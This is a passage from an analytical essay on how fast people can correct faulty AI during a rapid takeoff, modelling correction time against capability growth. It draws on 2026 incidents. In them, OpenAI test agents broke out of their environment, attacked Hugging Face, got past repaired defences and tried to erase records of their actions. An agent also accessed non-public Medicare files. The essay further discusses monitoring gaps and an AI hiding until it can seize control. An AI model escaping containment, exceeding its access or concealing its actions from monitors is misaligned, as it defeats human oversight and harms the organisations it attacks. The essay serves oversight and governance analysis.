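Most of the other evidence is what AI companies report about themselves. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's *When AI builds itself* (2026), published by Anthropic, reports that each engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Claude models from 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers half the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic also reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, and that the share of its research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. OpenAI reports that its systems routinely complete research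 tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues.

These are signs of very rapid automation, but they don't measure how fast AI research is going. More lines of code can mean that the same work was done with longer code. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would take 74% as long, so research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because the 26% doesn't include AI's help with the remaining work.

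OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less. The increase suggests that OpenAI finds these systems increasingly valuable, though it measures how much computing power they use rather than what they produce. OpenAI also acknowledges that GPT-6 fails some of the company's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

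Outsiders can't check most of this. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI workers, and this split is one of the main things needed to estimate *r*. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures in a standard form.

### Better at AI research, or better at everything

AI could speed up AI research considerably without soon becoming superintelligent. Tom Reed discusses this possibility in *The Goodhart Singularity*, a May 2026 essay in which he admits to making claims "often flippantly". He argues that AI companies have narrowed their search for general intelligence to coding and AI research, and that a system that excels at those need not excel at anything else. Automating AI research therefore need not soon lead to superintelligence in every field, though Reed writes that people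 naturally infer it will.

Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow abilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for the loop to accelerate. They expect the fastest gains in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, and slower gains where AI depends on data from the outside world.

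Even within AI research, progress could come in spurts, and the first months of a spurt might look from outside like the start of an intelligence explosion. Suppose that a model's training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage a thousand times cheaper cuts the total cost by just under half, and the total can then barely fall further until AI can improve the other stage too.

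This matters most for forecasts that treat a takeoff as complete once progress reaches a certain pace. Research on algorithms could reach ten times its present speed within 18 months while superintelligence in the usual sense was still years away. The gap could also close suddenly if a narrow system discovered an algorithm that let AI learn a new field from very little data. AI's abilities outside AI research would then start to catch up quickly.

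## How fast is too fast to correct

In most recent forecasts, a takeoff lasts a year or two. Whether that is long enough to repair a faulty AI depends on the correction time, which runs from the appearance of a fault to a working remedy. In that time, people have to notice that something is wrong (detection), find the cause (diagnosis), choose a response (decision), carry it out (action) and confirm that it worked (checking).

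A developer can do all of this itself, because it holds the records of what its AI did and can switch the AI off. A state usually has to wait for someone to report the fault. Its officials then have to confirm it, work out whose job it is to respond, and use the legal powers they already have. If those powers aren't enough, they need a new law, and they can check the result only by inspecting companies that may not welcome it.

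### Growth during a correction

AI keeps improving while people work on the remedy. If the correction takes a time L, and capability doubles every D, then by the end capability has grown by a factor of

2^(L/D)

A remedy designed for the AI that showed the fault may fail on the more capable AI that exists by then. Suppose that it still works after capability has grown by a factor of M, but no further. People correct the fault in time only if

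L < D × log₂(M)

With M = 4, the remedy works through two doublings of capability. If capability doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace for the length of tasks AI can do, people have eight months to act. If it doubles every day, they have two days.

Nobody knows M, and it must differ from one remedy to another. A filter that blocks one trick may be useless as soon as an AI finds a second, so its M is barely above 1. A rule that companies must report accidents within a week keeps working as AI improves, provided the companies notice the accidents. With a doubling time of four months, an M of 1.5 allows about ten weeks and an M of 64 allows two years, so the answer depends heavily on a number that is mostly guesswork.

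D is also only a proxy. Researchers measure how fast task length, benchmark scores or effective compute doubles, but none of these directly measures an AI's ability to get around a remedy. That ability could lag behind the benchmarks for years, then jump when an AI learns one new skill. M also has to use the same measure as D. Suppose human reviewers can check work that would take a person up to 40 hours, and AI can now do eight-hour tasks. M is then 5 in task length, and a four-month doubling time leaves just over nine months before the reviewers fall behind. The inequality is useful for comparing delays, but it can't show that any of them is safe.

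### A developer's correction

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until about a week later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the peak began and seven days after it ended. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 5% in nine days and 4% in seven.

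Detection took most of this time. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown party, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. Diagnosis then took about a day and required both companies. OpenAI knew that its agents had behaved strangely and Hugging Face knew that it had been attacked, but they connected the two only when they compared notes and found the same stolen credentials in both investigations.

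OpenAI's technical report on the incident suggests counting from an earlier date. Agents had been leaving one another messages through a shared software service since May, and around 26 May an internal team noticed this and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders linked it to a test of the agents' hacking ability, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI traced the attack 23 days after that alarm and 55 days after 26 May. Over those 55 days, capability would have grown by a factor of 1.37.

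Even that is well within an M of 4, so the growth of AI had little to do with this failure. In June, people had already detected the activity and partly diagnosed it, but the correction stalled at the decision stage. OpenAI has since promised to set out which behaviour requires escalation and who has the authority to pause or end a test.

The next correction failed at the checking stage. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline and closed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again. They later got past the repaired defences through another previously unknown flaw. At a four-month doubling, capability grows by only about 1% in two days, so M was practically 1, and no realistic slowdown of AI progress would have made the fix work.

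The inequality also leaves out the harm an AI does before people stop it. After the alarm sounded on 19 July, responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the test, which is quick by most standards. In those hours the agents gained much wider control of OpenAI's research systems. Capability would have grown by about 0.1% in that time, so the danger came from how fast the existing agents worked. Containing them requires a response within minutes or hours, even if a permanent remedy can wait for months.

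### A state's correction

The Australian government waited much longer. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* dates the access to 18 June and OpenAI's notice to 10 September, 84 days later.

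Those two dates are in different time zones, however. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) places the access between about four and five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in UTC. The notice arrived early on 10 September, eastern Australian time. The gap is 83 days in either time zone, and if capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.6 in that time.

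OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after the access, following a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Australia, in an email to a public inbox for security tips. Government staff found the email a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

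Only five of the 88 days between the access and the confirmation came after the government received the email. Its own systems had failed to detect the agent, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Better detection would have helped a great deal, but OpenAI could also have cut the 88 days by a third, without any new technology, by telling the government on 12 August.

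The 83 days don't cover a complete correction either, because they end when the state first hears of the fault. According to Information Age, the incident strengthened the government's case for introducing a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. A law introduced that year would come 6.5 to 18.5 months after the access, and capability would grow by a factor of about 3 to 25 before parliament began to debate it.

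The European Union already has such a law, the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Its obligations for general-purpose AI models took effect a year later, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. With a doubling every four months, two years is enough for 64-fold growth. The Act shows how long a legal remedy can take, even without counting the years of drafting and negotiation before 2024. It isn't an example of a failed correction, because it wasn't a response to one particular fault and legislators chose the delay to give companies time to prepare.

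The table shows how much capability grows during each delay. The last column gives the shortest doubling time at which a remedy with an M of 4 arrives in time.

| Delay | Length | Growth if D = 4 months | Growth if D = 2 months | Growth if D = 12 days | Shortest workable D if M = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI traces the July attack | 9 days | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 4.5 days |
| Australia hears of the June access | 83 days | 1.6 | 2.6 | 120 | 6 weeks |
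| EU rules become enforceable | 2 years | 64 | 4,096 | Too large to mean anything | 1 year |

The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues estimated corresponds to a doubling time of 12 days. At that pace, OpenAI's nine days would still be short enough, but Australia's 83 days would not. The European timetable is already too slow for any remedy that fails after fourfold growth.

The two-month column may soon be the relevant one. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, so outsiders can't judge the estimate. The four-month figure may already include some of this acceleration, in which case halving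 it would count that part twice.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce that estimate. If capability were doubling every two months, it would have more than doubled in that time. Anyone setting a deadline for correction therefore has to do so before knowing exactly how fast AI is improving.

### When the doubling time shrinks

A takeoff doesn't have to have a single doubling time. In Bostrom's 18-month example, the doublings get shorter until capability goes to infinity. Near the end, capability is roughly inversely proportional to the time left. If T is the time left when a fault appears, capability grows during the correction by a factor of about

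T / (T − L)

With M = 4, the time left when a fault appears must therefore be at least a third longer than the correction takes. An 83-day correction works only if the fault appears at least 111 days before the end. At the 111-day mark, the machine is about 6.5 times as capable as it was at crossover. A nine-day correction works for faults that appear up to 12 days before the end, by which time the machine is about 65 times as capable as at crossover. A two-year correction can't succeed at any point in the takeoff.

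So the total length of a takeoff isn't enough to tell whether people can correct a fault. On this curve, a government with Australia's delay can keep up for more than a year, but then falls behind for nearly four months. A developer with OpenAI's delay could still correct faults for most of those four months, so everyone would depend on the developer then. This is awkward because the developer may have caused the fault and may lose money by fixing it.

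The example also suggests that early faults deserve much more attention than their immediate harm would justify, because a small fault in the first months might be the last one of its kind that governments have time to investigate.

### Faster corrections

AI can shorten the correction time, and it seems to have done so at Hugging Face. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that Hugging Face's staff and agents had already stopped the activity on their own systems and were using AI models to reconstruct what had happened. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a freely available Chinese model. That is a good result for an attack involving some 700 agents, though nobody can say how long it would have taken without AI, and a victim can notice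 an attack more easily than a company that doesn't know its agents have escaped.

If AI sped up every step of a correction by the same factor as AI progress, L/D would stay the same and the speed of the takeoff wouldn't matter. Forethought argues this won't happen, because faster technology doesn't make people think, talk or learn any faster, and many institutions work to fixed schedules. It compares the result to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

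Suppose that OpenAI's nine days consisted of eight days of searching, which AI could do ten times as fast, and one day of human discussion, which it couldn't speed up. At ten times the present pace, the correction would take 1.8 days, and capability would grow by a factor of 1.11 in that time. The factor would be 1.68 without any help from AI, and 1.05 if AI sped up the discussion too. AI therefore removes most of the problem in this example, but the day of discussion would take up more than half of the correction time. Detection also matters more than any other step in both of the 2026 cases, and searching through records is the kind of work AI does well.

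People can also make decisions faster, but the decisions are often worse. Forethought gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis. In its example, if history had run ten times as fast, the crisis would have lasted 31 hours and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

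A better approach is to make some decisions beforehand. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) reports that the research organisation RAND advises the United States to prepare "break-glass plans" for responding to AI crises and to train officials who understand the technology. If a plan specifies which alarm stops a test, nobody has to argue about it when the alarm sounds. Such a rule might have stopped OpenAI's test on 27 June, eleven days before the agents escaped again.

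But these plans only cover faults that somebody has imagined. OpenAI's responders had procedures for a security breach, but the company later concluded that the agents' behaviour didn't fit neatly into its categories for either safety or security incidents.

### Pauses

A pause gives people time in which capability doesn't grow. If developers stop for a period P during the correction, capability grows only by 2^((L − P)/D), and the condition becomes

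L < D × log₂(M) + P

A pause that lasts for the whole correction makes any correction time short enough, as long as the fault isn't already doing harm.

OpenAI has twice paused some of its work over incidents like this. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

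With a doubling time of four months, an 11-day pause prevents only about 6% growth. The pause was more useful because it gave OpenAI time to look for flaws. The company set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, and they found unknown flaws, including routes to the live internet. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October. After the July repair, it had resumed testing within a day or so, and its agents had found the next flaw for themselves.

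Outside checking took longer, and for some weaknesses it was unfinished three weeks after training had resumed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several more weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions hidden from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

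States would need much longer pauses to keep up. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for an extra year or two. With a four-month doubling and an M of 4, that would extend the time for a correction from eight months to between 20 and 32. The European rules took two years, which would fit if the extra time were at least 16 months. The extra time he requested is therefore about the right length for a legal remedy, but it would be wasted if legislators waited until the end of it to begin.

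A pause by one company slows only that company. If a rival's AI continues to double in capability every four months, the remedy has to work on the rival's AI too, and by the same deadline. OpenAI's 11-day pause therefore gave it time to repair its own systems but gave governments almost no extra time.

In lectures in November 2026, Christiano argued that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later in an emergency (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). On this view, the early slowdown is meant to shorten every later correction. He also warned that shutting down a swarm of AIs that had escaped control would be harder than it sounds.

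He thinks there may be little time left for this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports Christiano's view that AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Mother Jones calls the early end of such estimates an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover. But Australia waited about three months for one email, and six to twelve months is only two to four times as long.

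### Faults that nobody corrects

All of these calculations assume that somebody eventually notices the fault. If nobody does, L is infinite and no doubling time is slow enough.

The AI Futures Project recalls how an AI model built into a major website began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. It posted abuse publicly for hours, and its owners briefly took it down. The correction began the same day because millions of people could see the problem.

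The 2026 breaches were much less visible. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. It found those incidents because it looked for them. OpenAI also found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter the records of what they had done, but the search was easier because they had written openly about these attempts in their reasoning. A model that kept such plans out of its written reasoning could have left investigators with much less evidence.

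Undiscovered faults also distort any estimate of L, because people can only measure the corrections they made. The nine days and the 83 days both come from discovered faults. If a tenth of serious faults are never discovered, the average correction time is infinite, however quickly people correct the rest.

OpenAI's decision on 27 June not to stop the test was a misjudgement, and its 29 days of silence towards Australia may have been slow administration. Inaction is harder to remedy when people know about a fault and choose not to correct it. The AI Futures Project gives antibiotic resistance and climate change as examples of problems that people wish earlier generations had tackled decades sooner. The correction time for such a problem depends mainly on when somebody is willing to pay for the remedy. A slower takeoff helps only if people become more willing to pay over time, and they may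 become less willing if whole industries come to rely on the faulty AI.

### Whether the debate asked the question

In their best-known exchanges, both sides of the takeoff debate have often discussed how much time people would have to make corrections, but they have rarely estimated how much time people would need.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the world could stop a two-year takeoff. Both estimated the time available, but neither said how long governments would take to find the machine, agree that it was dangerous and act together. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is based on economic growth, so a takeoff could meet it and still be too fast for a legislature that needs several years to pass a law.

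The 2025 dispute between Collier and Harms was about whether people can learn enough from weaker AIs to get the critical one right. Harms valued a long period of adaptation and ideally wanted progress to be extremely slow, but he didn't say how long the period should be. A commenter on Harms's post expected a better learning algorithm to produce a jump in ability, perhaps within 24 hours, and thought that even a jump lasting weeks would include no useful intermediate steps. The commenter didn't say how many weeks would be enough.

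The same gap appears in the AI Futures Project's reply to Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who see AI as a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on auditing and monitoring, which would let people intervene when necessary. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable early on because they give people time to find better solutions. Neither side says how long an intervention would take or how much time the controls would provide. This matters more for Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that people can prepare better for far more advanced AI once the world has reached the stage before it. Their advice is sound only if that stage lasts longer than the preparations take.

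Bostrom is the clearest exception, since he sorted takeoffs by what people could still do during them. The delays of 2026 fit his judgements fairly well. A nine-day delay is too long for a takeoff that lasts hours or days, and the European Union's two-year delay would outlast many takeoffs he called moderate. Forethought is another exception, because it compares the speed of technology with the speed of human decisions, though it doesn't say at what ratio correction fails. Chan and colleagues are a third, because they warn that squeezing years of progress into months would create urgent problems of oversight and control.

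A commenter under Yudkowsky's December 2008 post on hard takeoff, one of the few people to give a figure, didn't expect people to be able to react even if the takeoff lasted six months. A thousandfold gain in six months means a doubling about every 18 days, and an M of 4 then allows a correction time of about 37 days, enough for OpenAI's nine days but not for Australia's 83. But the commenter's reason was that they expected the AI to stay hidden until it could take control very suddenly. If it managed that, a takeoff of six years would give people no more chance to react than one of six months.
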